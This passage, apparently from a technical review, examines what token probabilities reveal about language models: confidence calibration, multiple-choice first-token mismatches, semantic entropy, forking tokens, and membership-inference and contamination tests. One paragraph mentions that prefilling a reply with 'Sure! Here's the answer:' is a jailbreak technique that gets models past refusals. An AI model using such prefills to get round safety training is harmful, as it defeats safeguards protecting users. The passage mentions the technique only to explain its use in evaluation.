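| Stated, with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence did better on all three, and having the model list several guesses with a probability for each helped a lot on two of them. The researchers got the idea from people, whose confidence also becomes more accurate when they have to consider alternatives.

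The first row, however, is based on sampled answers, because most of these models were closed and gave no token probabilities. Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. If the true probability is 0.5, a share estimated from ten draws has a standard error of 0.16. This noise can't fully explain the row's worse calibration, since doubling the draws for GPT-3.5 didn't meaningfully improve it. For the Claude models, they also kept the default top-p of 0.7, which makes the most common answer look more certain than it is in the full distribution. The paper is good evidence that stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among ten samples, but weaker evidence that it was better calibrated than the token probabilities themselves.

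Better calibration also did not always bring better ranking. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by how accurate a model stays as it answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. On this measure, Claude 1's sampled probabilities outscored its stated confidence (with one guess) by 0.915 to 0.839 on TriviaQA and by 0.786 to 0.663 on SciQ. GPT-4's two scores were close on TriviaQA, and its stated confidence scored much higher on TruthfulQA.

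Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ran the comparison with real token probabilities. They took five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which made 20 combinations. A prompt asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. The researchers then froze the guess and the stated confidence, and used prompt scoring to read the probability of the guess after different preceding texts. For guesses of several tokens they took the geometric mean, so an answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The averages over the 20 combinations were:

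| Confidence in the same answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability where the model wrote the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token probabilities ranked answers much worse than stated confidence did when measured after the bare question, but better when measured where the model had actually written the answer. A researcher could therefore reach either conclusion about ranking from the same answers. Changing the context reversed which one did better on AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations, by a margin too large to put down to chance, and on ECE in the same number.

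The two ECE figures for token probability look identical only because they are averages. The mean score of an answer was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 where the model wrote it. The lower scores were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations, and the higher scores were overconfident in all 20. The higher scores usually gave the lower ECE when accuracy was above 50 per cent, but never when it was below. A model can therefore get a good ECE because its usual level of confidence happens to match the difficulty of the test, which is one more reason to look at ranking too.

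Most of the difference between contexts came from the instruction in the prompt. Telling the model to give a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to move the AUROC comparison from clearly favouring stated confidence to slightly favouring the token probabilities. This is probably because a chat model given only a question tends to start with a full sentence, which makes the one-word answer "Paris" improbable even if the sentence would almost certainly name Paris.

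The probabilities beat stated confidence on both averages when they are read where the model wrote the answer, which seems fairest. Small models are poor at stating confidence, though, which makes it easier for the probabilities to do better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, give a figure close to the maximum more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of the output distribution separated right answers from wrong ones much better. In 2023, the closed models that Tian and colleagues tested were already generally better at stating confidence than Llama 2 70B, so the small-model results may understate how well the best commercial models can do it.

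Kim and Kang also found that when models rated someone else's answer, their stated confidence hardly differed between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and it changed with how the correct answer was written. The models tended to favour their own wrong answers, too.

When Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, states its confidence in an answer, it draws on more than the answer's token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested this by examining the network's internal activity at the line break after the answer. This activity explained 38 per cent of the variation in stated confidence beyond what summaries of the token probabilities could explain. An evaluator who has both the stated confidence and the token probabilities may therefore learn more than from either alone, though the extra information isn't necessarily accurate. Gemma's stated confidence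 had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as in Kim and Kang's models.

Researchers can also ask a model whether an answer is right and read the probabilities of its possible replies. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of the "True" option, which they call P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) stayed close to 50 per cent and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, and on short-answer tasks it improved further when the prompt also showed other answers the model had sampled.

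*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the idea to confidence stated as a number. After the model writes "0.", the researchers take the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next, rescale them to sum to one, and use them to weight an average of the midpoints of the ranges the digits stand for. If 9 has a probability of 0.6, 7 has 0.3 and 2 has 0.1, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.82. Greedy decoding would have written a number starting with 0.9. With confidence calculated this way, training the model to state calibrated confidence raised the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.877 on the kinds of question it had trained on. The models in that study write a reasoning trace before they answer, which changes what a probability at the answer means.

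For short answers from a model whose probabilities are available, newer evidence suggests that token probabilities identify likely errors better than stated confidence does, if they are read in the right context. But every model can state its confidence, and most users see only that measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) asks evaluators to specify which measure they tested, since a model can be calibrated on one and not on the other. Because either measure can easily come out ahead, that seems the minimum evaluators should report.

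### When the first token isn't the answer

Many of the results above depend on the probability of an answer letter as the first token of the reply. But chat models may instead begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, and then the highest-ranked letter may not be the option that the full reply chooses.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens in six open-weight chat models. For each question they noted the letter with the highest first-token probability, let the model write out its reply, and had a trained classifier decide which option the reply had chosen. The MMLU prompts explicitly asked for a single letter. Five of the six models gave these results:

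| Model | Letter and written answer differ | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

On the opinion-poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues assembled, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2 per cent. Refusals caused a good part of that, and Santurkar's team had reported few refusals. The prompt also strongly affected which letter was chosen. When it included a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B chose C about 85 per cent of the time by the first-token method, compared with 32 per cent when the prompt simply told it to start with a letter.

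The probabilities are correct in these cases, but they can be misread. If a model is about to write "Sure", the four letters might share 1 per cent of the probability. Their ranking then shows only what the model would do in the rare event that it began with a letter, so it is a mistake to rescale that 1 per cent to 100 and treat the result as the model's answer. Even when a letter is the most likely first token, it can mislead. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) points out that "A" may be the start of "A possible answer could be C".

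Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) strengthened the case for reading the text in a follow-up paper, *Look at the Text*. They shuffled the order of the options and measured how much each model's choices varied, using entropy in bits. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 when they read the choice from the first token and 0.68 when they read it from the written answer. For Gemma 7B, it was 0.87 and 0.56. Gemma usually opens with "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space, so they also tried reading a later position. That helped a little, but the written answers were still more stable. For Mistral 7B, where the letter and the text seldom disagreed, both methods gave 0.52.

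The Mistral result is also the first point in defence of using the letters' probabilities. The objection applies to models that ignore the requested format, and testers can check whether theirs does by adding up the letters' raw probability, as Santurkar's team did, or by generating a sample of full replies and counting the mismatches. If the letters hold 98 per cent of the probability, the model will nearly always start with one, leaving the much smaller risk that the letter is the first word of a sentence rather than an answer.

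Cappelletti and colleagues propose a fix for the models that fail the check. They prefill the start of the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the probabilities of the letters straight after it. In tests on eight open-weight models and 14 benchmarks, this raised every model's average accuracy, by between 1.8 and 25.9 points, and they report better calibration for all eight. Gemma 2 9B went from 33.9 to 72.1 per cent on MMLU, so the plain first-token score had missed more than half of the questions it could answer. Asking for the right format in the prompt instead brought that model to 70.2 per cent, but lowered Mistral-Nemo 12B's score from 65.1 to 58.1. Prefilling also lowered some scores, including Gemma 7B's, which fell 13 points on a test of moral decisions.

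Prefilling requires an interface that lets the user start the model's reply. It is a fair test only when the goal is to measure which answer the model picks if it has to choose, as on an exam. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, where an opening like "Sure! Here's the answer:" can get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. On an opinion poll, it may similarly produce a confident view on abortion or immigration from a model that would have declined to give one. The written reply is better evidence of what users experience, even if measuring it takes many samples.

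## Can they separate doubt about meaning from doubt about wording?

A model's probability for an answer is divided among the different ways of wording it, so one wording can have a low probability even when the answer as a whole has a high one. Asked for the most populous country in North America, a model may put nearly all its probability on the United States but split it between "USA", "United States" and "The United States of America".

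*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and reports that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, ranks "USA" above "Canada" as an answer to that question, but "Canada" above the rarer "U.S. of A." GPT-3 also gives "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as a completion of "The bar closed because", and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less likely even though it is nearly the same explanation.

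One way to correct for wording in multiple-choice tests is to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:". One test question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle", but not "bathtub", which a model would more naturally write. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.00001 after the lead-in and 0.001 after the question, while "puddle" has 0.001 and 0.005. "Puddle" is still more probable after the question, but its corrected score is only 5, so "whirlpool bath" wins with a score of 100. With the largest GPT-3, this correction raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on one set of science questions (OpenBookQA) and lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent on another (ARC Easy).

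A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that competition between wordings was the cause. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when competition could change a model's choice. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, all other strings share 0.10. Even if they were all synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, so competition can't have changed the choice. When the prompt included the options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5 per cent of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions, on each of three datasets. Listing the options is therefore enough to deal with competition in most such models, though it lowered the accuracy of some models that had only learned to predict text. It doesn't help with free-text answers,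 because nobody can list those in advance.

### Dividing by length

Free-text answers also vary in length. The usual correction, length normalisation, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives the log of the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Length normalisation can reverse the order of two answers for a bad reason. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that after "Business &", the token "Finance" is almost certain. Suppose a model that sorts news articles gives the three tokens of "Business & Finance" probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.99, and gives the single token "Sports" 0.4. The product for "Business & Finance" is 0.089, so the model is more than four times as likely to write "Sports". But normalisation ranks "Business & Finance" first, because the two predictable tokens raise its geometric mean to 0.45 even though the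 model gave "Business" only 0.1.

There isn't much theory behind length normalisation. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret it as an assumption that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests it had a large effect on CoQA, where questions are about a given passage and some answers are long, but none on TriviaQA, where answers are a word or a short phrase. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) likewise reports only small and inconsistent changes on short answers about images, but good results on long ones. Holtzman's team suggest that length may be a rough proxy for how rare a text is in general, which would make dividing by length a crude version of their own correction. Normalisation does not group answers that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and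 "It is Paris" still count as two answers.

### Adding up probability by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues proposed a measure that treats them as one, semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further in the journal *Nature*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question (they use ten) and record the token probabilities.
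2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A second language model judges this with the question in view, because "Paris" on its own doesn't claim anything.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals to sum to one.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

If $P(c)$ is the rescaled total for group $c$, the result is:

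$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It is Paris" with probability 0.35 and "Rome" with probability 0.25. The entropy over the three strings is 1.08 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The first two answers mean the same thing, so their combined probability is 0.75, and the entropy over the two meanings is 0.56 nats.

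The missing 0.52 is doubt about wording. Once the model is going to say Paris, its choice between the two phrasings has an entropy of 0.69, and it says Paris 75 per cent of the time, which gives 0.69 × 0.75 = 0.52. This split is always exact:

$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + H(\text{wording given meaning})$$

A model's output distribution lets someone separate doubt about meaning from doubt about wording if they can see enough of the distribution and know which strings mean the same thing.

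Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. They used trivia, general knowledge, life science, real Google queries and maths word problems, with 400 test questions from each set, and six open-weight chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The averages over the 30 combinations were:

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), the probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.698 |
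| Entropy over strings, with length normalisation | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Entropy over strings is the most useful comparison here because it uses the same token probabilities. Semantic entropy outperforms it by 0.10, and the main difference between them is that semantic entropy groups strings by meaning.

### What the probabilities add to a count

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't use token probabilities. It sets $P(c)$ to the share of the samples that fall in the group, so seven Paris answers and three Rome answers give 0.7 and 0.3. They needed it because GPT-4 didn't return token probabilities at the time. They report that it performed about as well as the full method on the open-weight models, where they could run both. It also beat both alternatives they tried on 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21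 people.

For sentence-length answers, ten samples compared for meaning were about as useful without their token probabilities as with them. This counts against the idea that token probabilities are always the richer source. The reason is probably that ten long answers are usually ten different strings, which together cover only a small part of the distribution. Adding up the probabilities of the answers that share a meaning therefore gives little information about that meaning's true share beyond what counting those answers provides.

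Kuhn and colleagues' earlier results seem to give more support for using the probabilities. With OPT 30B, an open-weight model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on CoQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA, while counting the distinct meanings among ten samples scored 0.66 and 0.79. But that count is two whether the samples split nine to one or five to five. Also counting the answers in each group, as Farquhar's version does, would probably close some of the gap.

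Probabilities ought to help more when answers are short. In the Paris example, estimating the Paris group's share by counting ten samples gives a standard error of 0.14. With the probabilities, each string has to appear only once to give the exact share of 0.75, and there is a 92 per cent chance that all three appear within ten samples. If all ten samples are the same string, counting gives an entropy of zero, although other meanings could still have a combined probability of up to 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). If the interface reports a probability of 0.97 for that string, other meanings together have at most 3 per cent.

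*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents an estimator that requires each meaning to be at least as probable as all its distinct sampled wordings together. The paper argues that this can make estimates of semantic entropy much more accurate, though more accurate estimates won't necessarily help catch many more wrong answers. Estimates can also be improved using counts alone. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) includes a count-based estimator that allows for meanings that haven't appeared in any sample.

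Better grouping seems to matter more than either. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) gave entailment models 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity score was only 0.29. When an entailment model splits such a pair, the measure counts doubt about wording as doubt about meaning. Farquhar's team describe a case where the method separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Kuhn and colleagues had checked 300 judgements by hand and found 92.7 per cent of them right on TriviaQA and 95.5 per cent on CoQA. But they used ordinary samples, while Hoche and colleagues picked pairs likely to cause trouble.

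Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on a model's own answers, treating two correct answers to a question as equivalent and a correct and an incorrect one as different. Using this replacement improved existing methods in 120 of 126 tests. The best combination reached an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest method without it. This gain is far larger than the gain from using probabilities in Farquhar's comparison.

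The replacement also improved scores that use the token probabilities of a single answer. It estimates how relevant each token is to the question, so "Paris" can count for more than "indeed". Scoring a single answer this way may be the better use of the probabilities because it needs no further samples.

### Where an answer could have gone another way

Semantic entropy compares finished answers, but token probabilities also show where the model might have switched to a different answer. The probabilities at the end of a long answer often no longer show this uncertainty. A model that has just written several sentences about one actress will name her at the end with a probability close to 1, however low the probability of her name was when the model first chose it.

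Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call a token a forking token if swapping it for a probable alternative leads to a very different outcome. They looked for such tokens in texts written by GPT-3.5. At every position they took each alternative with a probability of at least 5 per cent, put it in place of the original token, and sampled 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$ at position $t$, the overall distribution at that position is:

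$$o_t = \sum_w p(w)\,o_{t,w}$$

A sudden change in $o_t$ from one position to the next marks a fork. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked to identify an American actress born on a given date. The correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Confidence in the final answer was around 40 per cent at the start of the text and close to 100 per cent at the end.

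The probabilities show which alternatives are worth trying and supply the weights $p(w)$. At most 20 tokens can have a probability of 5 per cent or more, so a full top-20 list includes them all. Suppose "Mia" had a probability of 0.6 and "Robin" 0.4, and each always led to its own actress. The weights would then give the exact split between the two answers, whereas ordinary sampling would need 2,400 completions to get the standard error down to one percentage point. Using the probabilities saves much more sampling here than it does in semantic entropy.

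Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions per task, using a statistical test for abrupt changes to identify forks. They found at least one fork in 63 per cent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, 43 per cent on MMLU, 27 per cent on school maths problems and none on a task about tracking coin flips. Some forks were at tokens that look unimportant, such as an opening bracket. Analysing each text took about a million tokens and cost roughly $2.

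With only 30 continuations, a probability near 0.5 has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so chance variation can look like a change of course. In a follow-up, *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 continuations per alternative on 100 MMLU questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models. Most of the apparent swings disappeared, but a few sharp forks remained. They also pooled results from neighbouring positions between forks, which made 30 continuations about as informative as 100 in one set-up. The pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones near the largest forks.

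Looking for forks with token entropy takes much less compute than resampling, because it needs only the distributions from a single completion. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in step-by-step solutions "forking tokens". The cut-off was an entropy of 0.672, close to that of an even choice between two tokens (0.69). But the doubt at such a position may be only about wording. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's", which has high entropy but no effect on the answer. A cut-off can also miss real forks. If one token has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, the entropy is only 0.20, even if the second would reverse the conclusion. High entropy is therefore a reason to resample at that position to see whether the outcome changes.

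In maths, small tokens can carry a lot of meaning. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used model confidence to choose branching points in solutions to competition problems, and found that 83 per cent of them came during or right after a key reasoning step, often at an equals sign, a minus sign or a variable. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a small Llama model that wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its sum. The word "invited", which led to the right answer, was among the model's top three choices in place of the comma. The paper gives only three such cases, as illustrations, but they show that a token leading to the right answer can rank near the top even when greedy decoding produces the wrong answer every time.

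### Errors without any doubt

All of these measures work only if the model gives some probability to another answer. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one attempt and the wrong one on the next. If a model has instead learned a common misconception, all ten samples may repeat it. Semantic entropy is then zero in both versions, each key token may have a probability near 1, and there is no fork to find. The researchers say their method doesn't cover such cases.

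In Kuhn and colleagues' tests, OPT 30B's ten samples had an average of 1.77 distinct meanings on the CoQA questions it got wrong. For the average to be that low, all ten samples must have had the same meaning on at least 23 per cent of those questions. Some of these may not be real errors, because the researchers marked answers by their word overlap with a reference. On TriviaQA, where the model had no passage to read, the average was 3.89, so disagreement in meaning was a much better warning sign there.

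Comparing different models can expose some of the errors that one model repeats. *CoE* (2026) proposes a measure for groups of models that also rises when each model is confident but they disagree. Comparing them won't help if they all learned the same mistake from similar training data. Testing a model on questions with known answers can show how often it is confidently wrong, through its calibration error, but can't identify which of its new answers are confidently wrong.

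## Can they show what text a model was trained on?

Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in the training data, so the model should give a text in that data a somewhat higher probability than it would have otherwise. In membership inference, a tester uses the probabilities the model gives to a text's tokens to try to decide whether the text was in the training data. Authors could look for their own books this way, and evaluators could look for contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, which can inflate a model's scores.

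Some texts are easier to predict than others, whether or not a model was trained on them. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two made-up examples and a standard score that should be higher for training data. An unseen text with common words like "boys" and "great" scores −0.88, while a training text with rarer words like "erudite" and "conundrum" scores −2.94. A useful score has to separate the effect of training from ordinary predictability.

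### Four ways to score a text

The simplest score is the average loss, the mean negative log-probability of the text's $N$ tokens:

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

It is the logarithm of perplexity, and a low value counts as evidence that the model has seen the text.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least likely tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that a seen text has fewer of them. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is the average log-probability over $M$, the $k$ per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

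$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

They tried values of $k$ from 10 to 50 and settled on 20.

Suppose each word in the sentence "The keeper fed the gulls cold porridge before every storm" is one token, and that training on this sentence would raise the probabilities of "cold" and "porridge" and leave the others unchanged.

| Token | Probability if unseen | Log-probability | Probability if seen | Log-probability |
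|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| keeper | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| fed | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| the | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| gulls | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| cold | 0.005 | −5.30 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| porridge | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| before | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| every | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| storm | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |

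With $k$ at 20, Min-K% uses the two least likely of the ten tokens. If the model hasn't seen the sentence, these are "porridge" and "cold", and the score is −5.76. If it has, they are "keeper" and "fed", and the score is −4.26. The scores differ by 1.50, while the average loss differs by only 0.53 (3.29 versus 2.76) because it includes the eight tokens that don't change. But the tester sees only one of the two scores, and can't tell from the sentence whether the line between seen and unseen text belongs at −4 or at −6.

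Min-K%++, a later version, compares each token with the alternatives at its position:

$$z_t = \frac{\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average log-probability at that position, with each token in the vocabulary weighted by its probability. This equals the negative entropy. $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the same log-probabilities. The final score is the average of the lowest $k$ per cent of the $z_t$ values.

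In the bridge example, Model A split most of its probability between "Yes" and "No" and gave "It" a probability of 0.01. Model B put nearly all of its probability on "Yes" and gave "No" 0.01. Min-K% scores both tokens −4.61. Min-K%++ scores "It" −5.2 and "No" −6.2, so it counts an improbable token as stronger evidence of unseen text when the model strongly favored another token.

Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, measure the distance to the most probable token instead of the average:

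$$g_t = \frac{\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \max_v \ln p(v \mid x_{<t})}{\sigma_t}$$

The score $g_t$ is zero when the text's token is the model's first choice and negative otherwise. The rationale is that confident wrong guesses should be rarer in text the model has seen, because each training update pushes down hardest on the most probable wrong token at a position. Memorised text also tends to come in phrases, so the method averages $g_t$ over a few neighbouring tokens before taking the lowest $k$ per cent.

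Kwak and Kim intend this to penalise confident mistakes more than Min-K%++ does, but it doesn't always do so. In the bridge example, the two tokens get −5.5 and −6.4, slightly closer together than before.

All four scores require prompt scoring because the tester, not the model, supplies the text. The average loss and Min-K% use only the log-probabilities of the text's own tokens. Min-K%++ and Gap-K% also use $\sigma_t$, which depends on the entire vocabulary, so a top-20 list can only approximate it. This is probably why Zhang and colleagues report a Min-K% result for GPT-3 but none for Min-K%++.

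Papers label these requirements inconsistently. Shi's and Zhang's teams call a method "black-box" even if it uses token probabilities, while Kwak and Kim call the same access "grey-box". *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) uses "grey-box" only for testers who also have part of the training data.

### Test sets that give the answer away

To test such scores, researchers need texts they know were in a model's training data (members) and texts they know weren't (non-members). Shi and colleagues built a test set called WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. The members are pages from before 2017, and the non-members are pages from 2023 onwards, which the tested models could not have seen. Min-K% reached an average AUROC of 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for the average loss.

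Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, instead used the Pile, a public dataset with separate training and test portions. Pythia, a family of open-weight models, was trained on the first portion and not the second. Both portions come from the same sources and the same period. Kwak and Kim ran all four scores on WikiMIA and on MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan's team made from the Pile. These are their AUROCs for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model:

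| Score | WikiMIA, 128-word texts | MIMIR, Wikipedia | MIMIR, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.658 | 0.535 | 0.511 |
| Min-K% | 0.707 | 0.542 | 0.515 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.718 | 0.579 | 0.517 |
| Gap-K% | 0.750 | 0.586 | 0.520 |

The model is the same in every column, and the first two columns both use Wikipedia text. Most of the apparent success at telling members from non-members disappears when both come from the same period. On web pages, the best score is barely better than chance.

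Dates probably explain the difference. A page about a 2023 event mentions people, places and years that an older page doesn't, so a model trained on older text will predict it less accurately, whether or not its training data included comparable pages. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that simple classifiers with no access to the model could reliably separate members from non-members in test sets then in use. A high AUROC on such a test set is therefore no evidence that a score detects training data.

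The same problem affects the best-known claim about copyrighted books. Shi and colleagues chose their threshold for GPT-3 using excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. Min-K% separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.88. They then applied the threshold to excerpts from 100 copyrighted books in Books3, a collection of pirated books. For nearly 90 of the books, more than half of the excerpts were classed as training data. But the threshold separates famous old books from new ones, so an older book could be classed as training data because of its age, though GPT-3 may well have trained on Books3. Zhang and colleagues later got an AUROC of only 0.639 with Min-K% on book excerpts from the same benchmark, using a different GPT-3 model because OpenAI had withdrawn the original.

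Duan and colleagues tested five scores on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. None exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub, where scores reached about 0.7. One reason they give is that developers usually train a model on each text about once. In models trained on repeated data, the scores rose steadily with the number of repetitions. Another reason is that a model trained on a very large dataset has less room to memorise any one text.

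Another reason is that "unseen" text is rarely entirely new. Duan's team found that, on average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences (7-grams) in the Wikipedia non-members also occurred in the training data, as did 41 per cent of those in biomedical papers. Non-members with less overlap were easier to detect. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because GitHub had the highest overlap of these sources, 76.9 per cent, and also the highest scores.

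This overlap also makes it less clear what membership means. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in a training text, the scores strongly indicated that the altered version was unseen. An author whose book was in the training data in a slightly edited form would probably consider that result wrong.

Newer work hasn't changed these results much. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives results for Min-K%++ on five sizes of model. The highest scores are 0.542 on web pages and 0.551 on biomedical papers. GitHub is again the exception, with scores of up to 0.815.

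### Comparing against models that never saw the text

All of these scores lack a proper comparison, because nobody knows how probable the text would have been if the model hadn't trained on it. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) measures this directly. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a dataset, so that about half of them are trained on any given text. The text's loss has one distribution among the models trained on it and another among the rest, and the tester checks which distribution better fits the text's loss under the target model.

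Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried this on a large scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. After one pass through the data, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across model sizes, but did not rise or fall steadily with size. Doubling the reference models to 256 hardly helped.

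Repetition made a larger difference. The AUROC for a 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one pass through its data. Training it for two passes on half as much data, which takes the same amount of computation, raised the AUROC to 0.744.

No outsider could afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model, so an AUROC of about 0.7 is better treated as a rough upper limit for scores that need less compute in this setting. The limit may differ for the largest current models, which have at least hundreds of times as many parameters.

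Training text can be hard to detect even after fine-tuning on a small, specialised dataset, which should make detection easier. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, an open model fine-tuned to answer questions about patient records. They compared 10,000 question-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 that its developers held back. The average loss had an AUROC of 0.539, Min-K% about 0.51, and Min-K%++ between 0.514 and 0.549 depending on $k$.

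A loss threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the non-members correctly flagged 1.46 per cent of the members. If 1 per cent of the records being checked had been in the training data, only about 1.5 per cent of the flagged records would be members, so the flag would be almost useless for telling whether an individual patient's record was used.

The average loss still differed between the groups, at 1.962 for members and 2.216 for non-members. If losses in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUROC of 0.539 implies that standard deviation is about 1.8, or seven times the gap between the averages. The gap is too small to reliably tell whether a single record is a member, but with 10,000 records in each group, it is about ten times its standard error.

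The probabilities can therefore give clear evidence about a whole collection even when they give almost none about any one text in it. But a difference between group averages has the same weakness as WikiMIA, because the groups may differ in something other than membership. Nemecek and colleagues found that reworded versions of the questions and answers separated the groups just as well (0.540). This could mean that the model learned more than the exact wording, or that the held-back questions were slightly harder.

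### Shuffling a benchmark

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) found a way around this problem for benchmarks in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. A benchmark usually circulates as a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer it. The tester joins the questions in their published order, uses prompt scoring to get the log-probability of the whole text, and then does the same for $m$ random orders. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the file, is:

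$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order}}{m + 1}$$

If 3 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the published order, the p-value is 0.004.

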